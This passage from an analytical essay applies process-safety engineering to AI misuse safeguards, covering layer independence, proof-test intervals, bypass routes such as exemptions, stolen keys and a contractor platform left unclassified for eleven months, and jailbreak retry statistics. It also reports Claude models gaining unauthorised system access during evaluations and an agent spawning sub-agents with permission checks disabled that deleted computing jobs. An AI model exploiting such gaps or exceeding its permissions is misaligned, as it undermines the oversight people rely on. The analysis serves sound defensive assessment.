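### Partial credit for partly dependent layers

Two layers that share something can still give more protection than one. *Dependent, independent, and pseudo-independent protection layers in risk analysis* uses a gas pipeline example to argue that assuming full independence can be too optimistic, but that ignoring a partly dependent layer is too pessimistic. In Yang's table, adding a second AI judge cut the miss rate from 10.5% to 5.2%, which means it stopped about half of the dangerous actions that would otherwise have gone through. That is still well short of the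 tenfold reduction process engineers require of a separate layer.

The simplest solution is to treat the two judges as one layer with a measured failure probability of 0.052. The risk-reduction factor is then 19, instead of the 90 that multiplying the judges' separate figures would give. Eslamimehr shows that without a joint measurement, an assessor can claim only the better layer's figure, because the two layers can't fail together more often than either one fails. Primatech suggests that a cautious analyst use the worse layer's figure.

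Even the better layer's figure is reliable only if adding another layer does not interfere with that layer. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, seven safeguards together refused 83% of 100 harmless prompts. The expected figure was 60%, the share of prompts that at least one safeguard refused when tested alone. Some safeguards changed the text or the model's instructions, which affected later steps in the chain. An assessor should therefore test the complete system with its layers in the order they run.

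### Evidence that would show independence

The most direct evidence is a joint miss rate, which the provider measures by running the same prohibited requests through both layers and counting how many get past both. Separate accuracy figures for each layer can't replace it. When Yang added rules for cloud computing to the fixed-rule layer, that layer missed 20% fewer dangerous actions. But the new rules added nothing to a system that already had three AI judges, because every action they stopped was already caught by at least one judge.

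Proving that two layers rarely miss the same request takes a lot of testing. To show with 95% confidence that both layers miss fewer than 0.25% of prohibited requests, a provider needs about 1,200 prohibited test requests with no joint misses. Yang had 560 and could not establish independence for any pair. For three of the four pairs of fixed rules and an AI judge, there would have been too little data to establish it even if the layers had been perfectly independent.

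Measured independence also depends on the choice of test cases. On 558 risky commands collected by another team, Yang's pairs of fixed rules and AI judges were only about halfway between complete dependence and independence. None of these tests included an attacker who adapted to the safeguards, so they cannot support claims about such attackers.

The design of two classifiers can help explain why they perform well together and make that performance more likely to last. The case for crediting them separately is stronger if different people wrote their training examples from separately prepared lists of dangerous topics. It is stronger still if they use different signals, such as conversation text for one and payment records for the other. Separate teams should operate them on separate servers, so that one mistaken change cannot disable both.

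The provider also has to trace each layer through to its final action. Sakharov notes that different monitors at the Large Hadron Collider may all rely on the same equipment to dump the beam. Two AI classifiers may likewise send their decisions to one program that stops the answer. If that program crashes, it doesn't matter how different the classifiers are.

Evidence that layers are independent also includes records of which model ran. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for one of the judges, but Claude Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches, and in 36 of those only a field in the log showed the substitution. A provider that plans to run two layers on different models could end up running both on the same one, and might never find out without such a log.

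## Proof testing, bypasses and changes

When an older model took over part of the work of one of Yang's judges, the judge kept returning verdicts, and only a field in the log showed the switch. Process engineers call this a hidden failure, because nothing looks wrong until someone needs the safeguard. A classifier that breaks and lets everything through can stay broken for months, because the people who benefit have no reason to report it, whereas customers complain within minutes if it blocks everything. The provider has to look for hidden failures, usually with a proof test, in which someone deliberately creates a situation that should trigger the safeguard and checks that it acts.

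### How the test interval sets the failure probability

Suppose a safeguard suffers hidden failures at a steady rate of λ per year, and a team tests it every T years and immediately repairs whatever it finds. The chance of a failure in any one interval is about λT, as long as that number is small. The failure is equally likely to start at any point in the interval, so on average it has lasted half the interval by the time of the test. The expected downtime per interval is therefore λT × T/2. Dividing by T gives the share of time for which the safeguard is down:

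average failure probability = λ × T / 2

If demands arrive at random times, this is also the probability that a demand meets a dead safeguard.

Assume that a classifier service silently stops working once in two years on average, so λ is 0.5. With a yearly test, the average failure probability is 0.5 × 1 / 2 = 0.25. With a weekly test, T is 1/52 and the result is about 0.005. The service breaks down just as often in both cases, and the fiftyfold improvement comes entirely from finding the breakdowns sooner. (The approximation is slightly pessimistic when failures are frequent compared with tests. The exact figure for the yearly test is 0.21.)

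This is why process engineers attach a test interval to the credit they give. Bridges and Casarez allow a failure probability of 0.01 for a single spring-operated relief valve in clean service, but only if someone inspects and tests it at least every four years. Under the formula, those figures imply about one hidden failure in 200 years. Some industry standards permit five years between inspections, but the two consultants say the data do not support 0.01 beyond four.

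The formula also leaves out repair time, which counts as downtime if the provider keeps serving customers while it fixes the fault. A three-day repair would add 0.5 × 3/365, or about 0.004, nearly doubling the weekly-tested classifier's failure probability.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report applied similar reasoning to jailbreaks. The company had earlier expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. Against someone who used them, the classifiers would have a failure probability of up to 0.1 to 0.2, and even 0.1 would only just qualify them as a protection layer. In practice, Anthropic knew of no such jailbreak in more than six months, but jailbreaks that it found privately took longer to fix than it had hoped. If its output classifiers went down and the model answered harmful requests, Anthropic would treat that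 period as somewhat like one with a universal jailbreak in circulation, though worse.

### Tests that find only some of the failures

A weekly test earns the 0.005 only if it reveals every kind of failure. Suppose it reveals 60% of them, and the other 40% stay hidden until a thorough yearly review:

0.5 × 0.6 × (1/52)/2 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.003 + 0.100 ≈ 0.10

| Share of failures that the weekly test reveals | Average failure probability |
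|---|---|
| 100% | 0.005 |
| 90% | 0.03 |
| 60% | 0.10 |
| 0% (yearly review only) | 0.25 |

Nearly all of the 0.10 comes from failures that the weekly test misses. Testing daily would lower the total by only 0.0025, while raising coverage from 60% to 90% would lower it by more than 0.07. A provider with a limited budget should therefore widen its test before running it more often.

A narrow test of a classifier can miss failures. Testing only through the web app won't show that the classifier is off on the API, testing only in English won't show that the software skips text in another script, and testing only with last year's jailbreaks won't show that the classifier fails to recognise this year's.

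The last of these failures needs a different kind of test from the other two. A running test checks that text reaches the classifier, that the software compares the score with the threshold, and that the answer stops. It can use the same prompts every hour. The classifier should block all of them, so a single failure is a reason to call an engineer. A recognition test checks that the classifier can still tell misuse from ordinary use. It needs fresh prompts, because developers tend to train on the old ones, and it produces a miss rate rather than a pass or fail.

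A classifier can pass either test and fail the other. It may block all the fixed prompts while users have switched to wording it was not trained on. Or a laboratory copy may score 99% while the live system receives no traffic.

Anthropic described one test of each kind in its February report. It regularly sent the same sets of prompts to its models on Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and its own platform, and checked that all three blocked the same content. It also ran a bug bounty, with more than 100 active hackers a month and up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak. The hackers worked on eight biological questions through a separate model address set up for them. The bounty is good at finding new ways to disguise those questions, but hackers using that address would not discover that the classifier was off somewhere else.

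### A test for each mechanism

In the proof test for a blocking classifier, a tester sends a prohibited prompt, called a seeded request, through the live path from an account that looks like any other customer's. The tester then confirms that the system stopped the answer, logged the flag, and passed it to any software that bans accounts. The account must not be marked in a way that changes how the system handles it, since the test would then show only how the system treats testers. Each route to the model needs its own seeded requests, and the tester should choose prompts whose answers would do no harm if the block failed.

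A rate limit is the easiest control to test. A script sends one more request than the cap allows and checks that the software refuses the last one. If the provider claims that the cap applies jointly to linked accounts, a more demanding test spreads the requests across several of them.

To test account termination, the provider can open test accounts, have them break a rule according to a script, and measure how long each account stays open and how much it can do in that time. After the ban, the tester tries to return with a new email address, then with the same payment card, then from the same device. These attempts are important because OpenAI's enforcement failed at this stage in the Tumbler Ridge case. The provider can also run test accounts that follow the rules but imitate the travel, odd hours and shared networks of real customers. This would give it some idea of how often it bans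 innocent people.

Testing an identity check requires forged and borrowed documents. Using a forged passport is generally a crime, so the tester needs legal authorisation and the agreement of the company that runs the check. The test should include altered photographs, entirely synthetic documents, and real people who pass the check with their own passport and then hand over the account. Such stand-ins defeat the control without forging anything, so a test that used only forgeries would overstate how well the check works. The test should also include genuine documents from many countries to measure wrongful refusals.

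Human reviewers need timed drills with the same pass rates that the consultants Bridges and Casarez require of plant operators, which are 90% for a failure probability of 0.1 and 99% for 0.01. Their auditors also ask how operators learn that something is wrong, whether the plant has written down the response, and how operators would notice their own mistakes. Unless a site has its own data, they use a minimum of five minutes for an accident that someone can stop from the control room and 10 to 20 minutes for one that requires action out in the plant.

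A provider can run such drills by adding invented cases to the review queue without telling reviewers which ones they are, so that the reviewers are no more alert than usual. Suppose they make the right decision in time on 285 of 300 cases, or 95%. That is enough for a tenfold credit but not for a hundredfold one. The time limit must be based on how quickly the harm happens. If an intrusion takes two hours and cases wait six hours in the queue, the reviewers get no credit for stopping it, however accurate they are.

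### How many tests without a failure

If a safeguard fails with probability p each time, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure probability is below p, a tester needs enough passes that a safeguard as bad as p would have produced them no more than 5% of the time:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

| Failure probability to rule out | Tests needed with no failures | Tests needed with one failure |
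|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 46 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 473 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

The number of clean tests needed is roughly three divided by the failure probability, so each tenfold increase in credit requires ten times as many tests.

Software can be tested much faster. The plant with twenty operators needed about fifteen years to collect 299 drills, while a script can send 2,995 seeded requests in an afternoon. But the requests have to differ. Sending one prompt 2,995 times is close to a single test, because a classifier that blocks it once will probably block it every time. The calculation also treats the tests as a random sample of real demands, which is doubtful when users search for requests that get through.

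Other mechanisms are harder to test in bulk. A provider could open 299 test accounts to measure its bans. It might manage 29 attempts to get past its identity check with good forgeries and paid stand-ins, but hardly 2,995. A failure probability much below 0.1 would therefore be difficult to demonstrate for that check, even if it were true. The provider also has to restart the count whenever it changes the safeguard in a way that could affect the result. If a company retrains its classifier every month and claims a failure probability of 0.001, it needs about 3,000 new test requests every month.

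### The UK institute's five steps

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out a process for AI developers in five steps:

1. State the requirements that the safeguards must meet.
2. List the safeguards in a plan.
3. Collect and document evidence that they are sufficient.
4. Plan regular reassessment.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the reassessment plan together justify the claim.

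Under the first step, a developer can rewrite a rule from its usage policy, such as a ban on using the model for malicious cyberattacks, as a requirement that safeguards prevent such use. It should also state which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes about them. A tester can check this requirement because it describes how the system must behave rather than how users must.

The plan in the second step covers three types of safeguard. System safeguards keep people who have access from getting harmful output, access safeguards keep attackers out, and maintenance safeguards keep the first two working. Proof tests are maintenance safeguards, and including them in the plan means that the developer has to account for them as it does for a classifier. The institute recommends that outsiders either gather the evidence for the third step or assess what the developer has gathered.

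The five steps leave the test interval and the pass mark to the developer. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a follow-up by the UK AI Security Institute and co-authors, gives an example of how to connect test results to a decision. Red-teamers estimate how much effort it takes to get around the safeguards. A model then converts that effort into an estimate of how much real misuse the safeguards prevent. After release, the developer keeps measuring, for instance through repeated evaluations or a jailbreak bounty, and strengthens the safeguards or changes the deployment if the estimated risk gets too high.

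This is closer to what a process engineer would want, since it ties a test result to a required action. Its weak point is the continuous signal, because repeated red-teaming mostly measures recognition and will miss a safeguard that is switched off on a route the red team never uses. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, addresses part of this problem by recommending that developers report whether safeguards are adequate for each major deployment configuration instead of once per model. The same model may have different safeguards on different platforms and access tiers.

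### The closed block valve

As in the refinery example, a relief valve protects nothing if someone has left the shut-off valve beside it, called a block valve, closed, and the chance of that is 1% to 4%. The failure probability of the whole arrangement is:

overall failure probability = b + (1 − b) × PFD

Here b is the chance that the bypass is in effect and PFD is the relief valve's own failure probability. With a PFD of 0.01, the result is about 0.02 if b is 1% and 0.05 if b is 4%, so a claim of 0.01 is invalid in both cases. Bridges and Casarez therefore use 0.1 for a relief valve with a block valve beside it, unless the site has auditable documents showing that people leave the block valve closed much less than one time in a hundred. They count any bypass as part of the protection layer.

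For a usage policy, b is the share of prohibited requests that reach the model by a route where the safeguard is off. Suppose a classifier misses 1% of the prohibited requests it checks, and 3% of prohibited requests bypass it. The overall failure probability is about 0.04, so the risk-reduction factor is 25 instead of 100. A perfect classifier would raise the factor only to 33, because 3% of prohibited requests would still bypass it.

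The effect of an exemption depends on the share of prohibited requests it covers, which may differ greatly from its share of customers or traffic. A few hundred exempt biologists are a tiny fraction of a provider's users and, if well chosen, will send an even smaller fraction of its malicious requests. But an attacker who learns that an exempt account exists has a good reason to steal it.

### Routes where enforcement is weaker or absent

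| Route | What may be missing | What takes its place |
|---|---|---|
| Verification programmes for security and biology work | Some real-time blocking | Vetting of the applicant |
| Tailored government contracts | Some of the usual restrictions, and in some cases the classifiers | Contract terms, security clearances, isolated networks |
| Authorised resellers | Direct knowledge of the end user | The reseller's own checks |
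| Unauthorised proxies | Any link between an account and a person | Detection of the account pool |
| Cloud platforms | The provider's access to conversations | Real-time classifiers and the host's own checks |
| Downloaded open-weight copies | All enforcement on the developer's servers | Whatever training built into the model |

In February, Anthropic allowed one large life sciences company up to 10,000 exemptions from the biological and chemical classifiers, and a few hundred other users also had exemptions. Since November 2025 it has granted exemptions in large organisations to individuals who can show a need, instead of to the whole organisation, as before. This change reduces b without improving the classifiers.

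An October 2024 plan on Anthropic's policy page (Anthropic, 2026) describes the vetting of such partners as a "compensating control". In engineering, the term means a substitute for a safeguard that is out of action. Here, people's judgement about an organisation replaces a classifier that acts on every request. For exempt users, the provider has replaced an engineered control with an administrative one, so the usage rule again depends mostly on those users' obedience.

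The vetting also doesn't protect credentials after an exemption is granted. Anthropic lists stealing an exempt customer's API key as one way an attacker could get lasting help, and it pays outside firms to search for leaked keys, especially those of exempt organisations. If one exempt credential in a thousand leaked each year, 10,000 exemptions would create ten ways around the control each year.

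Exemptions can still be justified. A vaccine laboratory that can't ask about viruses has little use for the model, and plants also isolate relief valves for good reasons. But the risk assessment has to count the exemption, and the cleanest way is to treat exempt users as a separate scenario. That scenario needs its own estimate of how often someone misuses an exempt account and its own list of layers, which excludes the classifier.

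A government contract can change a usage rule or the safeguard that enforces it. Anthropic's usage policy allows contracts that adapt its restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal authority. If the contract permits a use that the general policy forbids, that use is no longer a breach for the safeguard to stop. If the contract leaves a use forbidden but the classifier is off, that is a bypass. Claude Gov, a product for US government users on classified networks, doesn't require the classifiers, and Anthropic is willing to serve as many cleared users as its capacity allows. Anthropic notes that millions of people hold the necessary clearances. Clearance is a serious check on a person, but it was designed to protect secrets. A provider that relies on it to prevent weapons development would need evidence that it works for that purpose too.

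Cloud platforms are a partial bypass. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* give the company no access by default to what customers type into Claude on Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI, because Amazon and Google host those services. The real-time classifiers can still block requests there, and Anthropic uses identical test prompts to check that they do. But a ban that depends on Anthropic staff reviewing past conversations cannot, by default, be enforced there. The terms make an exception for "Covered Models", whose inputs and outputs Anthropic may keep and review even if the customer had agreed on zero retention. An assessor would therefore need to know which models are covered before crediting account reviews for cloud customers.

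Resale is harder to measure. The usage policy applies to customers of authorised resellers and bans unauthorised resellers, but banning proxies does not help the provider identify who is behind them. For an open-weight model, b is 1 on every downloaded copy, so hosted enforcement earns no credit against people who run one.

Sampling leaves gaps as well. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of Anthropic's second risk report, lists the share of internal traffic examined by the company's offline monitors, which look for misbehaviour by models the company uses internally. One monitor covered 25% of the important actions of common coding agents but 0.2% of some other traffic, and the security incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating occurred where coverage was 0.2%. At that rate, random sampling has a 1 in 500 chance of examining a single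 harmful exchange and about an 86% chance of examining at least one exchange from a campaign of 1,000, so the monitor can be a reasonable safeguard against long campaigns while being close to worthless against a single act.

### Eleven months on one route

Anthropic's contractor platforms are the clearest disclosed case of a safeguard that was off without anyone noticing. Outside workers use these platforms to produce training data by conversing with models and rating them. Constantin reports that the biological classifiers did not run there from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these classifiers, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access. Outside vendors had vetted them, often weakly, and Anthropic later judged that a malicious person could probably have been hired.

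The cause was a software flag meant for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the recording of anything the classifiers would have flagged. With no records, reviewers received no cases, and the dashboards for that route would have looked as if nobody had asked a forbidden question.

The lack of flags was a clue, because even a good classifier produces false alarms. At the 0.05% refusal rate that Anthropic measured on real traffic in the winter of 2025–26, 133 million exchanges would have led to about 66,000 refusals. The contractors' requests and the classifiers in use were different, so the true figure could be much higher or lower, but it should not have been zero, especially since some of the contractors were paid to ask for harmful material. An alarm for "no flags this week" is easy to add, and it catches a failure that disables both the classifier and the log.

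Seeded requests from a contractor's account would probably have found the gap within one test interval. The February risk report, published while the gap was still open, describes regular test prompts on Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and Anthropic's own platform, and a periodic inventory of where the company's models were deployed. Anthropic has since acknowledged that it did not consider the contractor platforms as a source of risk in that report. More frequent tests on the three listed platforms would not have found the gap.

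After the discovery, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message people had sent during the period. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and 378 of the remaining 440 were deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the last 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found a handful of conversations with possible dual uses but no clearly concerning misuse. This suggests that little or no harm resulted, but it is not evidence in favour of the safeguard, which would also have been absent if one of the 50,000 had been dangerous. Anthropic changed its rating of the risk in February from very low to low, and concluded that other similar gaps were now more likely.

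The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees, citing how long such mistakes last and how much traffic they affect. He thinks anyone who claimed to have got past the classifiers would quite likely have found a way around them rather than a jailbreak that worked against them. If he is right, a bounty for jailbreaks tests the stronger part of the defence.

Other disclosed cases were shorter. A few contractors obtained an API key through a flaw in a data collection platform, which let them use Mythos Preview without biological classifiers for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes, so nearly all of the exposure came before Anthropic knew. A bug also weakened a defence against distillation on one platform for a few days after Fable 5's launch.

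A deliberate bypass can still go wrong. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes three incidents, which the company reported in July 2026, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Evaluators had turned off the cyber safeguards to measure what the models could do, and relied on a closed test environment to contain them. A third party had misconfigured that environment, so the models could reach the internet. With those safeguards off, isolation was the main remaining protection, and someone should have tested it before the evaluation began.

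In another case that rud.is describes, old instructions caused an AI agent at Anthropic to start other agents with their permission checks turned off. People discovered this when one of those agents deleted a large number of computing jobs. Whoever wrote the instructions may have had a good reason at the time, but a bypass with an expiry date would have forced someone to decide whether that reason still applied.

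### What has to happen before a change

Many hidden failures begin with a deliberate change. Before changing a process, sites in the strictest programme of the US chemical accident rule must address the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety and health, any changes to operating procedures, how long it will last, and who must authorise it. Like-for-like replacements are exempt.

These five matters fit a classifier's threshold quite well. Suppose customers complain about wrong blocks and the product team wants a looser setting. The technical basis is the complaint data and the distribution of scores. The effect on safety is the change in the miss rate, which the team measures by running both settings on the same labelled requests. Procedures may need to change, because fewer flags mean fewer cases for reviewers and fewer bans. If the setting is an experiment, it needs an end date.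 Whoever authorises the change should be accountable for the risk assessment and free to refuse, which may not be true of the person handling the complaints.

| Change | What can fail unnoticed | Test to repeat first |
|---|---|---|
| New or upgraded model | A probe trained on the old model misreads the new one | Recognition test and red-teaming on the new model |
| Threshold | Misses rise while complaints fall | Miss rate on the same requests at both settings |
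| Policy text | The classifier goes on enforcing the old rule | New requests for every rule that changed |
| Account flag or exemption | One type of account loses blocking, logging or both | Running test from that type of account |
| New platform or reseller | Traffic starts before enforcement does | Running test on the new route |

Changes to policy text are the easiest of these to overlook, because editing a document doesn't look like an engineering change. A new prohibition takes effect on the announced date, but a classifier enforces it only after someone has written training examples and retrained it. Until then the new rule is an administrative control, even if it is listed with rules that software enforces. When a rule is relaxed, the classifier continues to block what the policy now allows until it is retrained. And if a new policy permits a use only with prior approval, as OpenAI's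 now does for some national security work, the enforcement software needs a record of who has approval, which retraining on conversations can't provide.

Anthropic generally runs a dedicated bug bounty before it deploys a significant change to its classifiers. When it loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards in August, it also checked the retrained classifier against harmful requests before release. Both practices are sound management of change for the classifier itself, but it is difficult to decide which changes are significant. A very small piece of software, a flag that marks some traffic as internal, did more to disable the biological classifiers than any known jailbreak.

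Dropping a test also counts as a change. In 2025 Anthropic planned to run slower, more powerful classifiers on stored conversations to find jailbreaks in use and estimate how often people discovered them. By February 2026 it had given this work lower priority because the results were not useful enough to act on. That may have been a sensible use of staff, but any failure probability calculated on the assumption that such monitoring would reveal hidden failures would have needed recalculating with a longer interval between tests.

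Bridges and Casarez add an audit to the tests, typically after the first year and then every five years. The auditor takes about five causes and ten safeguards from each hazard analysis and traces each one to its maintenance schedule and latest test record. An auditor of an AI provider could pick claims from a risk report, such as "classifiers block this content on all platforms", and ask for the date and result of the last test on each platform.

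An audit based on the risk report would still have missed the contractor platforms, because the report did not include them. The auditor also has to list every credential that gives access to the model and check which safeguards apply when each one is used. That list needs updating more often than every five years, because a provider can add a new route to the model in a day.

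## What a failure probability means when users adapt

A run of passed proof tests supports a failure probability only if future demands resemble the tests. That is a fair assumption for a relief valve, because overpressure pushes on it in much the same way each time. But users of an AI model reword a request after a refusal and tell each other what worked. How often a classifier fails against them depends on who they are, how many times they have already tried and what they have read online.

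### Random and systematic failures

Two identical relief valves installed on the same day will probably stick at different times. Nobody can predict when corrosion or dirt will disable a particular valve, but the failure rate across many valves is fairly steady, and engineers can estimate it from maintenance records. These failures are random. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, defines a systematic failure as one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", which people can eliminate only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or something similar. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report on using AI in such systems, adopts this definition.

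Valves can also fail systematically, for instance if the designer made them too small, but nearly all of a classifier's misses are systematic. If it misses a request today, it will generally miss the same request tomorrow, until someone retrains it or moves the threshold.

Suppose a classifier misses the same 10 of 1,000 test requests every time and always blocks the other 990. The 1% miss rate is the chance that a request picked at random from the 1,000 gets through, but a user who has learned one of the ten gets through on every try. In practice, some randomness remains because a language model usually words its answer differently each time, and one version may score above the threshold and another below it.

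Testing more requests of the same kind makes the 1% estimate more precise, but doesn't make it apply to other kinds. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), distinguishes the inputs a system can expect in normal operation from those it may receive during an attack. For example, a few stickers on a road sign can make an image recogniser misread it. The recogniser's error rate on clean signs is weak evidence of its error rate on signs that someone has altered to fool it.

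### Rigour in place of a rate

Engineers had a similar argument about ordinary software. Until the 1980s, plants built the logic of their safety systems from electromechanical relays. Lundteigen (2026) recounts in *Functional Safety* that many engineers doubted programmable controllers could replace relays, partly because a software fault can stay hidden until particular operating conditions trigger it. The industry responded with IEC 61508, first published in 1998.

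The standard sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels, with level 4 the most demanding. Each level sets a range for the failure rate and requirements for how people develop the system. Lundteigen, who teaches the subject at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, says the levels include both because the calculated failure probability doesn't cover every type of failure and doesn't help an engineer choose a programming language or a way of checking code.

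The development requirements become stricter as the level rises. The standard highly recommends systematic or computer-aided checks on error-prone parts of a programming language at levels 3 and 4, but not at levels 1 and 2. Developers also check the output of each stage, from the specification to the finished code, against what the previous stage required. These requirements aim to make systematic faults so rare that they hardly matter, so that the calculated probability mainly describes random hardware failures.

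A blocking classifier's servers break down at random, but most of its failures are misses, which are systematic. A provider that claims a failure probability of 0.01 based on a test set is therefore assigning a rate to the kind of failure that IEC 61508 controls mainly by requiring a rigorous process.

### Current guidance on AI in safety functions

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, which is still in force, does not permit AI in safety functions, according to Lundteigen. The training data define much of what an AI system does, so its specification is vaguer than a conventional system's. Nobody can review what it has learned as they would review code, and its behaviour is harder to predict. Anthropic partly addresses the vague specification by writing a constitution for its classifiers, but they enforce what they learned from the training examples, which may differ from the constitution.

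The ISO/IEC technical report sets no requirements. It sorts AI technology into classes by how well the technology can comply with existing safety standards, and extends the list of methods for dealing with systematic failures. It also warns that if a model keeps changing in use, its behaviour moves away from what engineers have tested. The report's planned successor, a technical specification of the same name (ISO/IEC TS 22440), is to contain requirements. Comments on a draft of its third part closed on 11 April 2026. The specification was due this year but does not seem to have appeared by early December.

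A third edition of IEC 61508 is further along. The final vote on its first part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), closed on 13 November, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* puts publication in early 2027. According to the draft scope posted by BSI, the British standards body, the new edition will apply to software in AI class I, and to class II only in combination with TS 22440. It won't apply to class III software, though engineers can still apply integrity levels to the hardware that runs it. A classifier built from a language model is unlikely to be in class I, so a provider that wanted to follow the new edition would probably have to wait for TS 22440.

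The new edition will also require engineers to consider malicious and unauthorised actions when they analyse hazards, but it leaves the precautions against them to security standards. An integrity level therefore wouldn't certify that a classifier withstands people trying to defeat it, even if the classifier otherwise qualified.

The IET thinks testing alone is unlikely to show that an AI system meets the failure rates in the standards. For safeguards that seldom act, those rates range from 0.1 down to 0.00001. To show that it meets the strictest rate, a provider would need to test about 300,000 different requests without a miss. Even for the most lenient rate, it would need a reason to think the test requests resemble what users will send, and more testing of the same kind can't provide one.

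If an AI system can't meet the existing standards or satisfy equivalent principles, the remaining option the IET gives is to restrict it to areas that don't affect safety. Conventional guards can help restrict a robot this way, but they help much less with a system that has to judge conversations.

### Trying again

If each try has a probability p of getting past a safeguard, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is:

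1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each try has a 1% chance of getting past a classifier, a user has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries, 63% in 100 and 95% in 300. A classifier that stops 99 requests in 100 would therefore stop few people willing to spend an afternoon trying.

Real tries aren't independent, and the dependence can make the result better or worse than the formula predicts. Someone who sends the same request 100 times will usually get the same refusal 100 times. Users also differ. Suppose 99 in 100 don't know how to disguise a request and never succeed, while the other one always succeeds. The average success rate per try is still 1%, but after 20 tries each, only 1% of users have succeeded, rather than the 18% the formula predicts.

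A skilled user succeeds more often than the formula predicts, because they learn from refusals. If the model answers a question about one chemical and refuses a question about another, the user learns roughly where the boundary is. The chance of success may be 0.1% on the first try and 10% on the fiftieth. After a success, the chance on the next try is close to 100% until the provider notices and fixes the weakness.

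Sharing methods makes different users' successes depend on each other. If 1,000 people each make 20 independent tries with a 1% chance of success, about 182 of them succeed at least once. If one of them posts a method that works for everybody, the other 818 can succeed as well. The classifier's failures then come in bursts that an annual average would hide, with very few for months and many in the days before a fix.

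Bans change the calculation by limiting how many tries an account gets. Let p be the chance that a try succeeds and b the chance that a failed try leads to a ban. If the user keeps going until one or the other happens, the chance of success before the ban is:

p / (p + (1 − p) × b)

| Chance that a failed try leads to a ban | Success with one account | Success with ten accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% eventually | 100% eventually |
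| 1% | 50% | Over 99% |
| 10% | 9% | 62% |
| 50% | 2% | 18% |

The table uses p = 0.01 and independent tries. If each failed try carries a 10% chance of a ban, an account lasts about nine tries, so ten accounts provide about 92. The chance of at least one success is then close to the 63% for 100 tries without bans. Bans don't make any individual try less likely to succeed, but they raise the number of accounts a user needs.

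Only failed attempts trigger these bans, so a user who starts with someone else's working method may never trigger one. This is another reason a shared jailbreak does so much more damage than a private one.

### Safeguards that have to act every day

Multiplying the frequency of a cause by a failure probability works only for safeguards that rarely have to act. IEC 61508 calls this low demand and defines it as no more than one demand a year. For safeguards that have to act more often, the standard uses the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

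| Safety integrity level | Low demand: failure probability per demand | High demand: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

King's *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode* shows what goes wrong when analysts ignore the line. In his example, a team annually tests a safeguard that fails dangerously once in 25 years, or 0.04 times a year. Its average failure probability is 0.04 × 1 / 2 = 0.02. With one demand every ten years, the accident frequency is 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 a year, or once in 500 years. With 100 demands a year, the same calculation gives two accidents a year, which can't be right because the safeguard fails only once in 25 years.

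The correct formula for a simple safeguard is:

accident frequency = λ × (1 − e^(−DT/2))

Here λ is the dangerous failure rate, D the number of demands a year and T the number of years between tests. When demands are rare, the result is almost the same as before. When they are frequent, the bracket approaches 1 and the accident frequency levels off at λ, or 0.04 a year in the example, because a demand comes almost as soon as the safeguard fails. Using the low-demand calculation for such a safeguard overstates the accident frequency and can lead a company to buy a better device than it needs. In King's case study, a pressure safeguard with 22 demands a year needed level 1, but the low-demand calculation gave level 2.

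A popular model's classifier may face prohibited requests every hour, so it clearly operates in high-demand mode. If an assessor counted each new working jailbreak as a dangerous failure, even safety integrity level 1 would allow no more than about one in 11 years, which no provider could plausibly promise.

King's ceiling also depends on something that often doesn't hold for AI misuse. After a vessel bursts, everyone knows that the safeguard failed, and nobody restarts the plant until someone has repaired it. One failure therefore leads to one accident. After a classifier misses a request, the user has an answer and the provider may know nothing. One failure can then lead to many harmful answers:

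harmful answers per year = new weaknesses per year × days each stays open × uses per day

If two new weaknesses appear each year, and each stays open for ten days and is used five times a day, they are used 100 times a year in total. Halving either the time to a fix or the number of weaknesses would halve that total, but the provider can't work out either figure from a single failure probability.

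An assessor can sometimes get back to low demand by counting each sustained effort, rather than each request, as one demand. Thousands of people may ask about dangerous pathogens in a year, but perhaps only a few make a sustained effort to produce one. A failure probability then makes sense again, as the chance that a determined person eventually gets enough help, including through retries and replacement accounts. Tests of single requests don't measure that probability.

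### The example safety case

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, try to estimate it by measuring effort. A safety case sets out, step by step and with evidence, why people should accept a system as safe for a particular use. This one, which the UK AI Security Institute helped write, is about a hypothetical developer whose model could, without safeguards, help someone cause large-scale harm. The developer must show that the model with safeguards adds no more than a set amount of expected harm.

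The attackers have less than $30,000 and little relevant experience. An "attempt" means one of them spends more than two weeks trying to cause the harm. The developer has trained the model to refuse, checks requests and answers with classifiers, verifies identities, bans repeat offenders, pays for reported jailbreaks, and retrains the models every 24 hours to fix known weaknesses.

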